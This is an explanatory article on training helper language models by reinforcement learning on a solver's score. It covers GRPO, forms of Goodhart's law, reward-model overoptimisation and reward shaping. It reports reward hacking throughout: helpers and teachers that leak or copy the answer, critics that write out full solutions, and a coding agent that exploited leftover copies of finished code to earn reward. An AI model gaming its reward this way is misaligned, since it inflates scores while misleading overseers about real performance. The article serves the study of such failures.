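# How helper models trained on a solver's performance learn to raise the score without improving the task

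## How a helper is trained on a solver's score

A language model can write text to help another language model do a task, such as a hint before a hard problem, advice on a tax return, a critique of a draft program, or a description of a picture that the other model cannot see. The model that writes this text is the helper, and the model that reads it and then does the task is the solver.

Several research groups now train helpers by reinforcement learning, in which a model produces outputs, receives a number for each one (the reward) and shifts towards the outputs that received higher rewards. Unusually, the helper's reward is a downstream reward, meaning that a grader scores the solver's answer rather than the helper's hint. Good help tends to raise this reward, but so do some things that few people would call help, such as giving away the answer, using wording that happens to work on only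 one solver, or giving so much support that the solver never manages without it.

### One training step

Suppose the question q is "What is the sum of the first 100 odd numbers?", whose answer is 10,000. The helper reads q and samples several hints, meaning that it picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt can yield different hints. The solver then receives q and one of the hints, h, and answers. For mathematics, the grader can be a few lines of code that return 1 if the answer matches the known one and 0 if it doesn't.

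The solver samples too, so the same hint may lead to a right answer on one try and a wrong one on the next. Running the solver N times on the same hint and averaging gives a steadier figure:

$$R(q,h) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} r(y_n)$$

where y_n is the solver's n-th answer and r(y_n) its grade. The training algorithm then adjusts the helper so that hints with above-average rewards become more likely and the others less likely. The solver does not change.

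Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues (2026) describe this loop in *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* for a critic that advises an agent, a model that uses tools to work through a task in many steps. They stop the agent partway, sample 16 critiques at that point, and let the agent continue to the end after each. If a critique leads to success with probability p, the variance of its average reward over N runs is p(1 − p)/N, so extra runs reduce the noise but take more compute. Their main experiments used N = 1, so the reward for each critique was a single pass or fail. A trial with N = 5 fluctuated less late in training but ended at about the same performance.

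To turn rewards into updates, most of this work uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, or a close variant. GRPO gives each of the G outputs in a group an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

Suppose the helper wrote four hints for the odd-number question and a weak solver attempted the question four times with each hint. The invented rewards below have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.395.

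| Hint | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer is 10,000. | 1.00 | +0.50 | +1.26 |
| Work out 1, 1 + 3 and 1 + 3 + 5, and look for a pattern. | 0.75 | +0.25 | +0.63 |
| There is a formula for this. | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.63 |
| Use n(n + 1)/2 with n = 100. | 0.00 | −0.50 | −1.26 |

The update raises the probability of every token (a word or piece of a word) in the top two hints and lowers it for the bottom two, in proportion to the advantage. The formula doesn't take the hints' content into account, and the hint that states the answer is reinforced twice as strongly as the one that teaches a method.

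*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that a GRPO advantage measures an output only against others from the same prompt. The best of four poor hints therefore still gets a positive advantage if their rewards differ. If all four earn the same reward, every advantage is zero, so the helper learns nothing from questions that the solver always or never gets right.

GRPO also restrains changes to the helper in two ways. It clips how strongly a single update can reward a change in a token's probability, and it penalizes the KL divergence between the helper and a reference copy of it, usually from the start of training. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Not every project uses both methods. For example, the objective that Polezhaev and colleagues give has the clipping but no KL penalty.

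### Kinds of helper

The loop stays much the same whatever the helper writes. The table gives typical designs.

| Helper | Input | Output | What the reward measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | Question and its solution | Explanation | How probable the solution becomes for the student |
| Tutor | Conversation with a student | Next reply | Student's success after the conversation |
| Hint writer | Question, sometimes its solution | Short hint | Solver's success with the hint |
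| Adviser | Task, sometimes a first attempt | Advice | Score of the solver's final output |
| Critic | Task and the work so far | Analysis and suggestions | Success of the revised or continued work |
| Query rewriter | User's question | Reworded question or search query | Correctness of the answer that follows |
| Image describer | Image, often with a question | Description in words | Correctness of a solver that reads the description |
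| Problem writer | Topic or example problem | Practice problem | Solver's results on it, or improvement after practice |

Researchers use these names loosely. Polezhaev and colleagues use "advisors" in their title and "critic" in most of their text. The input column matters more than the name. A teacher has the solution while it writes. This is privileged information, meaning that it is available to the helper in training but missing when the solver works alone. An adviser usually has no more information than the solver.

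### Why train a helper at all

A developer who wants better answers would normally train the solver. Often that is impossible, because companies sell access to their strongest models without releasing the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The developer can still train a helper without the solver's weights, using only its answers, which anyone can buy. Because the solver stays fixed, training the helper on one task cannot reduce the solver's skill at others.

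Training on the solver's score also means that nobody has to define good help. Writing example critiques by hand is slow, and so is marking each step of an agent's work as right or wrong. In an interactive task, it may not even be clear which steps were wrong, since a fruitless search can still rule something out. In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that judging a critique of a program directly is hard but running the revised program against its tests is easy, so they train the critic on the test results and call this a "proxy task". On a set of competition problems, their solver passed 7.88% unaided, 8.36% after criticising its own work, and 11.76% after one revision guided by the trained critic. The critic had first been trained on example critiques that a model wrote with access to test results, so the improvement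 did not come from the downstream reward alone.

### Advisor Models

*How to Train Your Advisor* (Asawa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) presents Advisor Models, one of the simplest examples of this arrangement. A small open model, typically from the Qwen family, writes advice for each task. A cheap commercial model, called the student, reads the task and the advice and produces the output. GRPO updates the adviser using the score of that output, with one student response per piece of advice. In the simplest version, the adviser sees only the task. In a three-step version, the student makes an attempt, the adviser comments and the student revises. On long programming jobs, the adviser gives new advice every five steps.

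An untrained adviser can lower a solver's success rate. On a tax-filing test, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini got 64.8% of cases right alone and 52.0% with an untrained adviser. Training the adviser raised the result to 76.8%. On repairs to a software library, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash alone resolved 61.2% of issues in an average of 19.1 steps. With an untrained adviser, it averaged 13.7 steps but resolved only 52.6% of issues. With the trained adviser, it again resolved 61.2%, in an average of 14.4 steps. On translation from Kalamang, a language with very few speakers and hardly any written text, the trained adviser raised GPT-4o mini's score from 33.1 to 45.8 on a measure of overlap with a reference translation. A human expert scored 51.6.

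Asawa and colleagues then used the trained advisers with stronger models that had played no part in training. They did this because training with a frontier model would have cost thousands of dollars by their estimate, as 200 examples, 20 passes and 8 pieces of advice each require 32,000 calls. On a test of only 25 cases, the tax adviser raised GPT-5.2's score from 67.2% to 85.6%, a gain of 18.4 percentage points, which the paper's abstract gives as a relative gain of 27.4%. The abstract also reports 24.6% fewer steps for Gemini 3 Pro, but that figure matches the result for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini 3 Pro's steps fell from 31.7 to 26.3, or about 17%. For GPT-5 on Kalamang, the gain shrank to 1.6 points, presumably because GPT-5 already had most of what the adviser could supply.

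The adviser did not significantly improve GPT-4o mini's score on a standard set of competition mathematics problems. On Kalamang, the researchers used an open model as the solver, so they could also train it directly. Direct training raised its score from 31.2 to 42.4, while an adviser raised it to 39.0.

In one of their smaller tests, the adviser and student write reviews for named users, each with a preferred length that the adviser can discover only through the reward. One user, Matei, wants ten words. For his review of *Frankenstein*, the adviser recommended 500 to 600 words before training and eight to ten after. The trained adviser also added a finished sample review of eleven words. A student that copied this sample would score 0.91 out of 1 under the reward formula.

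### Three different targets

Is a ready-made review good help? That depends on the target, meaning what the designers actually want.

People who train a helper may want the helper and solver to do well together on new tasks. This is the goal of Advisor Models, and under it Matei has no reason to care which model wrote the sentence.

The goal may instead be for the solver to work later without help, in which case it is natural to call the solver the student. In *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025) train a teacher whose explanations become training text for a student, which then works on new problems without the teacher.

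People may also want the helper's text for its own sake. In that case, a description should match the image, a rewritten question should keep the user's meaning, and an explanation should account for the answer.

The hint "The answer is 10,000" earns a reward of 1.0 whether the goal is for the helper and solver to answer questions together, to teach a student who must later work alone, or to produce a hint for publication. It is acceptable, even ideal, for the first goal, provided the helper can also work out such sums on new questions. A helper that knew the answer only because the solution was in its training prompt could not help with the next question. The hint fails the student because it doesn't show how to find, for example, the sum of the first 150 odd numbers, while the hint about small cases leads to the rule that the first n odd numbers sum to n². It also fails as a published hint,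 since printing the answer under the problem spoils the problem.

When Polezhaev and colleagues tried their method on step-by-step mathematics, within a few hundred training steps the critic had begun writing out solutions for the solver to follow.

### Proxies and reward hacking

The solver's score is a proxy, a measurable quantity that training optimises in place of the target. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, defines the proxy gap as r* − r̃, where r* is the true objective and r̃ is the proxy. For the hint that states the answer, r̃ is 1. If the target is a student who can solve the next problem alone, r* may well be 0, which would make the gap −1.

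Goodhart's law is usually worded as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, and the Reserve Bank of Australia traces it to his paper on British monetary policy for a Sydney conference in July 1975. In training, the measure is a proxy for the real goal. The two often rise together at first, and continuing to optimise the proxy after they stop doing so is called overoptimisation.

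Designers can try to close the gap by adding bonuses or penalties that guide learning. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, writes this shaped reward as r′ = r + F, where r is the original reward and F is the added bonus or penalty. Cetin and colleagues, for example, penalize explanations that the student would find improbable given only the question. But a learner can exploit F too, as in the overview's example of a football-playing agent that gets a bonus for touching the ball and may learn to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win. F provably can't be exploited this way if it is the change in a fixed score assigned to each situation (with the later score suitably discounted), because the total reward then shifts only by a constant.

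Reward hacking is gaining reward in a way that does not serve the target. Formal definitions are stricter. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, reserve the term for cases where optimising the proxy leads to poor performance on the true reward. This leaves open how poor the performance must be, and *Correlated Proxies* (2024) sets the threshold by comparison with a base policy, meaning a reference way of behaving. In its traffic example, self-driving cars rewarded for average speed learn to block the on-ramps, which keeps highway traffic moving and raises the average while the cars on the ramps stand still.

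The choice of base policy can determine whether a trained helper counts as an improvement. The base policy could be the untrained helper or the solver with no helper. On the tax test, the solver scored 52.0% with the untrained helper and 64.8% with no helper. A trained helper that brought the score to 60% would beat the untrained helper but still leave the user worse off than having no helper.

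## Why a rising score can part from the goal

A helper's score diverges from its designers' goal when training produces outputs that raise the score for some reason other than better help. Most of the theory about this comes from settings without a helper, such as choosing among candidates, small simulated worlds and models trained on human preferences, so applying it to helpers takes some care.

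### Four forms of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) classifies proxy failures by cause. It uses G for the goal and M for the metric that stands in for it.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. If the metric M is the goal G plus a random error, choosing the highest M favors lucky errors as well as high G. Suppose a developer saves 20 versions of a helper, each of which would bring the solver to 60% in the long run, and tests each version on 50 questions. The best of the 20 will typically score about 73%, but on new questions it will average 60%. Every inexact metric has this problem. It makes the score overstate the gain, but it doesn't by itself reduce G.

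Extremal Goodhart occurs when the metric reaches values outside the range in which it tracked the goal. When hints are one to three sentences long, adding detail may help the solver both answer correctly and learn. But a helper that keeps adding detail eventually writes out the whole solution, and the solver then keeps answering correctly without learning.

In causal Goodhart, the metric normally reflects the goal through a chain of causes, and an intervention breaks that chain. One of Manheim and Garrabrant's examples is a teacher who changes students' grades, which raises the grades without teaching the students anything. Similarly, a right answer is usually evidence that the student understood the method, but not when a hint stated the answer.

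Adversarial Goodhart involves a second party with its own goals. In the standard story, possibly a legend, British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras, and people began breeding cobras for the money. A helper can end up in the same position as the breeders. Suppose a language model grades the solver's essays and gives higher marks to those that claim to have passed expert review. If the helper advises the solver to add such a claim, it will earn reward, and training will reinforce that advice whether or not the helper can be said to have goals.

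These forms of failure often occur together. For example, when a helper adds more and more detail until it states the answer, an extremal failure has led to a causal one.

### How a rare output takes over

Training can quickly make a helper's bad behavior more common. In an invented example, a helper writes two kinds of hint for a student. With a useful hint, the student solves 50% of problems and later solves 45% of similar problems without help. With a hint that states the answer, the student solves 98% of problems but later solves only 30% of similar ones without help. Before training, 2% of the hints state the answer.

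Suppose that training maximises the average reward R minus β times the KL divergence from the starting helper, where β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible helper under this objective has a simple form. It multiplies the starting probability π₀ of each hint h by exp(R/β) and rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1:

$$\pi(h \mid q) \propto \pi_0(h \mid q)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{R(q,h)}{\beta}\right)$$

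At β = 0.2, the factor is e^4.9 ≈ 134 for a hint that states the answer and e^2.5 ≈ 12 for a useful one, a ratio of about 11 to 1. This raises the odds of a hint that states the answer from 2:98 to roughly 22:98, so the share of such hints rises from 2% to about 18%.

| β | Advantage of leaking hints | Leaking share | Score with help | Later ability | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1 | 2% | 51% | 45% | 0 |
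| 0.2 | 11 | 18% | 59% | 42% | 0.26 |
| 0.1 | 122 | 71% | 84% | 34% | 2.2 |
| 0.05 | 14,765 | 99.7% | 98% | 30% | 3.9 |

Each halving of β squares the advantage, so the change is abrupt. At β = 0.2, the designers would see the score rise by eight points, but later ability would fall by about two and a half points, which a small test could easily miss.

The last column gives the KL divergence in nats, which are based on natural logarithms. If training makes an output with starting share p the only output, the divergence is ln(1/p) nats, or only 3.9 for a share of 2%. Making leaks rarer at the start gives limited protection. If one hint in a thousand stated the answer before training, the leaking share after training would be 11% at β = 0.1 but 94% at β = 0.05.

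Every grade in this example is correct. The student does give the right answer 98% of the time after a leak, and the harm comes only later, when the student has to answer without the hint. In practice, training moves a helper towards this end point in small steps and may stop well short of it, so the table shows which way training pushes the helper but not how quickly.

### Measuring the rise and fall

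Tracking how a score diverges from its target requires measuring the target throughout training, which is expensive when the target is human approval. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this expense by replacing the humans with a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a number. Developers normally train reward models on people's choices between pairs of responses. The researchers treated the scores of one reward model, with 6 billion parameters, as the truth. They used this gold model to choose the better response in each of 100,000 pairs, and trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of the choices. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and recorded the gold score throughout.

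They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n responses and the one with the highest proxy score wins. The other method was reinforcement learning. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these formulas fitted the gain in gold score:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}} - \beta_{\text{bon}}\,d)$$

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}}\log d)$$

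Here α describes the early climb and β how strongly the curve bends back. (This β is not the penalty strength in the hint example.) The slope is zero at the peak, which is at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n sampling and d = exp(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. Best-of-n sampling loses its whole gain at twice its peak distance, and reinforcement learning at e ≈ 2.7 times its peak distance. The formula for the reinforcement learning curve probably fails very close to the start, where its slope would be infinite.

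Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and only then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. The formula's values beyond n = 1,000 were therefore predictions. The formulas are still empirical fits without a derivation.

Larger proxy reward models led to higher gold scores. Under reinforcement learning, α could be held constant across proxy sizes while β fell smoothly as the proxy grew, so a larger proxy mainly delayed and reduced the decline in gold score. More preference data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation because it started with a higher gold score, but its score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller model's. Reinforcement learning needed a far larger KL divergence than best-of-n to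 make the same progress, so a KL divergence that is safe for one method is a poor guide to what is safe for another.

Why did the gold score fall at all? Regressional Goodhart can't explain it. If the proxy is the gold score X plus independent, normally distributed noise Z, and X is also normal, each extra point of proxy score brings an expected gold gain of

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

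If the noise has a quarter of the variance of the gold score, each extra point of proxy score raises the expected gold score by 0.8 of a point. Noise alone would therefore make the gold score lag behind the proxy but never drop. For this reason, Gao and colleagues attributed the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, meaning that the optimised responses had moved outside the range on which the proxy was trained. They thought their models were too weak for adversarial Goodhart and warned that the formulas might not hold for stronger ones.

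Those models belonged to the GPT-3 generation. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and asked how the amount of preference data limits the gain, something that Gao and colleagues had not managed to describe cleanly. Their answer is that the gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\,K\}}$$

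where M is the number of comparisons and K the KL budget. While K is the smaller of the two, this is the square-root climb of 2022. Once K passes log M, further movement brings no more gain and risks overoptimisation. Data therefore buys safety slowly. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, which raises the achievable gain by only about 41%.

A second result from 2026 changes the advice on choosing a reward model. Gao and colleagues had found weak evidence that two reward models with equal loss on held-out data hold up equally well under optimisation. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained language models to judge pairs of stories and then used them to train story writers. Judges that reasoned before giving a verdict were more accurate on a fixed test than verdict-only judges. But in seven of eight matched settings,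 writers trained with verdict-only judges reached a higher peak rating from the gold model. One writer trained with a reasoning judge peaked at 803 on an Elo scale, the kind used to rank chess players, and then fell to 501. By that point, a writer trained with an off-the-shelf reasoning judge of the same size was rated 542. The two kinds of judge also differed in how they were trained, so the reasoning itself may not be the cause. Larger judges still tended to be better for training, which agrees with the 2022 result.

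These results apply only partly to helpers. In all these experiments, the error is in a learned reward model, and a bigger model or more data can reduce it. If a helper's solver answers mathematics questions, the grader may make no errors, as in the hint example, so there is no such error to reduce. The curve for such a helper may still rise and fall, but there is no reason to expect it to follow the same formula.

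### When the turn comes

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives a geometric explanation of why the true reward can start to fall while the proxy reward keeps rising. It represents an agent's behavior by how often the agent takes each action in each situation. The possible combinations of these frequencies form a polytope, a solid with flat sides, and any reward function corresponds to a direction in it. Training moves the agent's behavior through the polytope in the proxy's direction. If that direction is within 90 degrees of the true reward's, both rewards rise at first. Then the path reaches a side of the polytope and has to follow it, and moving in this new direction may lower the true reward.

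The hint example becomes a case of this if we add a third kind of hint, one that confuses the student. After a confusing hint, the student solves 10% of problems with help and 20% later. A helper's mix of the three kinds of hint can be represented as a point in a triangle. Suppose the mix starts in the middle and training always shifts it in the direction that raises the score fastest.

| Stage | Confusing | Useful | Leaking | Score with help | Later ability |
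|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33% | 33% | 33% | 53% | 32% |
| Edge of the triangle | 0% | 31% | 69% | 83% | 35% |
| End | 0% | 0% | 100% | 98% | 30% |

At first, hints that leak the answer mostly replace confusing ones, and the student's later ability improves because the student learns more from a leaked answer than from a confusing hint. Once the confusing hints run out, the score can rise only if leaks replace useful hints, so each further gain lowers the student's later ability. A designer who checked later ability halfway through training would have found an improvement.

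Karwowski and colleagues tested how often such turns occur in small simulated worlds, including grids and randomly generated decision problems. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments, more often when the proxy was further from the true reward. Because they paired the rewards at random, this figure doesn't estimate how often turns occur with helpers. They also used the geometry to derive a stopping rule that prevented every fall but on average gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward.

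### Errors with thick tails

The quality of the highest-scoring outputs depends on how often very large errors occur in the score. If someone weighs thousands of parcels to find the heaviest and the scale is off by a few grams, the parcel with the highest reading will still be a heavy one. But if the scale occasionally adds 50 kilograms, the highest reading will probably belong to an ordinary parcel.

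El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study a metric M = G + ξ, where the error ξ is independent of the goal G. They keep only the options with the highest M and ask what happens to G as the selection becomes stricter. The results depend on the tails of the distributions of G and ξ, meaning how fast the probability of extreme values falls. A normal distribution has thin tails, while a power law, whose density falls like x^(−b), has thick ones.

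| Goal | Error | Effect of stricter selection |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | The goal keeps rising, though its correlation with the metric slowly fades |
| Evenly spread from 0 to 1 | Exponential | The goal rises and then levels off |
| Evenly spread from 0 to 1 | Power law | The goal rises, then falls back to the average without any selection |
| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail | The metric remains an excellent guide |
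| Power law | Power law with a thicker tail | Among top scorers, a higher score goes with a worse result on the goal |

El-Mhamdi and Hoang use "weak Goodhart" for cases where further selection on a metric is useless and "strong Goodhart" for cases where it does harm. Their results for thick-tailed errors suggest that even a metric with an overall correlation of 0.99 with the goal is safe only for picking roughly the top 14%, and that picking the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

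The assumption that the error is independent of the goal matters. If the largest errors come with the worst outputs, strict selection can make the goal arbitrarily bad, even when the error averages zero at every level of the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption. When the goal and the error are both normally distributed and the goal varies more than the error, dependence changes little and the goal keeps rising. When the error is thick-tailed and tends to be large where the goal is small, selection drives the goal down to its minimum. This happens faster when the error's tail is thinner, whereas with independent errors, thicker tails were more harmful.

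Dependence seems the more realistic assumption for leaking hints. In the two-hint example, the hint with the larger error also teaches less: the score exceeds later ability by 68 points for the leak and by 5 for the useful hint. The limits don't carry over literally, because a pass rate can't go above 100% and its error therefore has no endless tail. Top-scoring hints can still be the worst for the student, because the best way to get a perfect score is to give the answer away.

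### Why a bonus can make things worse

Designers who notice such a gap often add a bonus for good behaviour. A classic warning about such bonuses comes from Randløv and Alstrøm, who reported in 1998 that they had rewarded a simulated bicycle rider for driving towards a goal without penalising it for driving away, and that the rider circled near the starting point. *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides by Klassen (2016), gives a numerical example of the problem. Each move subtracts 1 point, reaching the goal earns 100, and a move in the right direction earns a bonus of 3. A move forward then gains 2 points and a move back loses 1, so going back and forth indefinitely earns 1 point per round trip.

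Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that a bonus is safe if it pays the change in a fixed score for each situation. With Φ(s) as the score of situation s, called its potential, a move from s to s′ earns

$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The right-hand side does not depend on the action a, and γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. In the bicycle example, a move forward now earns a bonus of 3 and a move back loses 3, so a round trip loses 2 points. The bonuses along a route cancel out except at its two ends, so the best behaviour under the original reward remains the best. Any other form of bonus that depends on the situation and action changes the best behaviour in some tasks.

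A typical bonus for helpfulness lacks this guarantee. If a helper writes one hint per question, its situation goes straight from "question" to "finished". The theorem requires the final situation to have a fixed potential, normally zero, so the bonus is −Φ(q) for every hint to question q. GRPO removes such a bonus when it subtracts the group's mean reward. The theorem therefore doesn't cover any bonus that favours one hint over another. For example, if a friendly tone adds 0.3 to the reward, a friendly hint with a pass rate of 50% gets 0.8 and beats a plain hint with a pass rate of 70%.

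A tutor that holds a whole conversation can raise its score by adding messages that don't improve the final answer. If each encouraging message earns 0.1 and a correct final answer earns 1, ten extra messages earn as much as a correct answer.

The theorem guarantees that a potential-based bonus doesn't change which hint is best under the original reward, even if that hint states the answer. At most, the bonus can change how quickly the helper learns to give it. Designers who want to discourage leaking have to change which hint is best, so they need a bonus or penalty without this guarantee and have to check how the helper responds to it.

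### Three sources of error

A helper's score can rise without the task improving for several reasons. The grader may mark the solver's work wrongly, the solver may react to the helper's text in an unusual way, or the conditions in training may differ from those in use. Fixing one of these problems does not fix the others.

*Graders.* In *Maco-RL*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a coding agent on several kinds of computer work at once, including CodeWorld, a set of tasks in which the agent adds features to existing software. Copies of the finished code remained in build folders, package archives and caches, and the agent sometimes found and used them. In one early run, it did so in 12.33% of all CodeWorld trajectories (complete attempts at a task) and in 42.84% of those that earned a reward. These figures imply that attempts using the copies earned a reward about five times as often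 as other attempts, and reinforcement learning favors behavior that earns more reward. Zhang and colleagues then removed the leaks they had identified and protected the test files from tampering. On a set of office tasks, a language model that graded too leniently let invalid tool calls pass, which contributed to repeated collapses in training.

This work involved no helper, but we can fairly safely infer that a loophole open to a solver is also open to a helper that advises it. The advice "Check whether the installed package already contains this function" would raise the solver's score on such tasks, so a helper that happened to write it would receive a higher reward. The helper would only need to write that sentence occasionally, as the helper in the example did with its 2% of leaks, and could do so without access to the files or any information that a loophole exists.

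*Solvers.* Even with a perfect grader, a helper may learn wording that works on the solver it trained with and on no other.

The last source of error is a difference between training and use, which remains even when the grader makes no mistakes and the solver is typical. It is the only error in the hint example, where the student has the hint in training but not later. The helper's circumstances can also change, as when a teacher loses the privileged information it had in training.

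## Teachers and tutors that give away the answer

A helper that has the solution can raise a student's score by passing it on. In 2025, two research groups trained such helpers, each with and without a part of the reward that discourages giving away the answer. Sakana AI, a Japanese company, gave its teacher the solution to every problem. The tutor at ETH Zurich, a Swiss university, received only the problems but could solve most of them.

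### A teacher with the solution in its prompt

Small models often learn to reason by imitating step-by-step reasoning written by a larger model, a process called distillation. Developers usually train the larger model to solve problems from scratch, which is expensive and doesn't guarantee that a smaller model can learn from its reasoning. Cetin and colleagues at Sakana AI instead gave a 7-billion-parameter model both the question and the solution, and trained it to write the reasoning that connects them. They call this model a Reinforcement-Learned Teacher. A student then trains on the question, the teacher's explanation and the solution.

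The ideal reward for an explanation would be the student's improvement after training on it, but measuring that would mean training a new student for every explanation. Cetin and colleagues used a cheaper proxy. They give a fixed student model the question, the explanation and the correct solution, and record the probability that the model assigns to each token of the solution. The first part of the reward is

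$$r^{\text{SS}} = \mathrm{avg}\{\log \pi_s(s \mid t, q)\} + \alpha \min\{\log \pi_s(s \mid t, q)\}$$

where q is the question, t the explanation, s the solution and π_s the student's probabilities. The average and the minimum run over the tokens of the solution. A log-probability is 0 for a token that the student is certain of and becomes more negative as the token becomes less likely. Unlike a pass-or-fail grade, this reward differs between explanations even when the student would fail with all of them, so GRPO can learn from very hard questions too.

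The student may assign a high probability to the solution for a bad reason. Language models tend to repeat text that is already in their prompt, so an explanation that contains the solution makes the solution likely whether or not it explains anything. The second part of the reward is a penalty for such explanations:

$$r^{\text{KL}} = \mathrm{avg}\{D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta(t \mid s, q) \,\|\, \pi_s(t \mid q))\} + \alpha \max\{D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta(t \mid s, q) \,\|\, \pi_s(t \mid q))\}$$

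At each token of the explanation, the KL divergence compares two predictions of what comes next. The teacher, π_θ, makes its prediction with the solution in its prompt, while the student has only the question and the explanation so far. (GRPO's own KL penalty applies as well.)

The question about the first 100 odd numbers illustrates this, with invented probabilities. If the explanation opens with "10,000", the teacher gives that number a probability close to 100%, but a student that has only the question might give it 2%. The divergence is then about ln(1/0.02), or 3.9 nats. If the explanation first works out the sums 1, 4, 9 and 16 and points out that they are squares, the student might give 10,000 a probability of 90%, and the divergence falls to about 0.1 nats. The teacher can therefore still state the answer, as every complete explanation must at some point, but the penalty is large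 when the earlier steps have not led up to it.

The full reward is

$$r = r^{\text{SS}} - \lambda\, r^{\text{KL}}$$

with λ = 3 and α = 0.01. Cetin and colleagues chose these values to give the parts of the reward roughly equal size at the start of training.

The minimum and maximum are there because an average can hide one bad token. Suppose an explanation contains a single unexplained leap with a divergence of 4 nats. The leap adds 0.04 to the average if the explanation has 100 tokens, but only 0.004 if it has 1,000, so a teacher could shrink the penalty by surrounding the leap with easy sentences. The maximum adds 0.04 at either length. The minimum similarly penalizes a single improbable step in the solution, which an average could hide among hundreds of predictable tokens.

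### Removing parts of the reward

Cetin and colleagues trained two more teachers, one without the KL term (λ = 0) and one without the minimum and maximum (α = 0). They then trained a new 7-billion-parameter student on each teacher's explanations of the same set of about 17,000 mathematics and programming problems. The table gives the percentage of questions each student answered correctly on a mathematics competition for American schools (AIME), a set of 500 competition problems (MATH 500) and a set of graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond).

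| Source of the student's training text | AIME 2024 | MATH 500 | GPQA Diamond | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 10.0 | 74.2 | 33.3 | 39.17 |
| Teacher without the KL term | 6.7 | 63.8 | 31.8 | 34.10 |
| Teacher without minimum and maximum | 23.3 | 79.0 | 40.0 | 47.43 |
| Teacher with the full reward | 23.3 | 82.8 | 42.4 | 49.50 |
| Edited reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 | 20.0 | 82.0 | 37.8 | 46.60 |

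Without the KL term, the teacher learned to repeat the solution. One problem was to calculate how many sheets of paper it takes to print N pages double-sided. The teacher's entire explanation was a copy of the model solution, including its headings and code, so the student's training text contained the solution twice.

Students trained on this text did worse than if they had not been trained at all. On AIME, which has 30 problems, correct answers fell from three to two, a drop too small to mean much. On MATH 500 they fell from 371 to 319, which is too large a drop to attribute to chance. The student probably learned to begin with a finished solution, which works when there is one to copy, but on a new problem it has to reason its way to one. Because the training was worse than none, it counts as reward hacking even under the stricter definitions that compare the outcome with a baseline.

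Without the minimum and maximum in its reward, the teacher padded its explanations, as the arithmetic of averages would suggest. They grew to almost twice the length of the edited R1 reasoning and repeatedly restated the same steps. With the full reward, they were 39% longer than the R1 text. The harm to students is less certain. The difference between scores of 47.43 and 49.50 comes from 19 problems on MATH 500 and about five science questions, so part of it may be luck.

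The full reward worked well. The small teacher's raw text produced a slightly better student than DeepSeek-R1's reasoning did, even though R1 has 671 billion parameters, almost a hundred times as many as the teacher, and developers had cleaned up its reasoning with another model before using it. A student with 32 billion parameters also did better with the teacher's text, averaging 73.23 against 71.47 with the R1 text. Sakana AI's public announcement gives the smaller student's results as 26.3% and 18.9%, but these figures match the relative gains over the untrained student rather than test scores.

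The announcement explains the reward by saying that if a student can easily understand the solution after an explanation, "that's a signal that the teacher did a good job". The experiment without the KL term is a counterexample, because copying the solution into the explanation made the solution highly probable, but students did worse after learning from it.

### What the 0.89 correlation covers

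Cetin and colleagues also tested whether explanations with higher rewards produce better students. Before reinforcement learning, they had the teacher write 16 explanations for each question and ranked them by the full reward. They put the top-ranked explanations into one dataset, the second-ranked into another, and so on, then trained a student on each of the 16 datasets. The correlation between a dataset's rank and its student's results was over 0.89. The top-ranked dataset alone gave 90% of the improvement that students got from the edited R1 reasoning.

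This is good evidence that the reward can rank the explanations that an ordinary model writes. It doesn't show that the correlation would hold after training, because training can make common the kinds of explanation that were rare or absent in the sample. If one explanation in 1,000 merely copied the solution, only about 1.6% of questions would have a copy among their 16 explanations. A reward that ranked every copy first could therefore still show a high correlation in this test, even though reinforcement learning would use it to drive the teacher towards copying.

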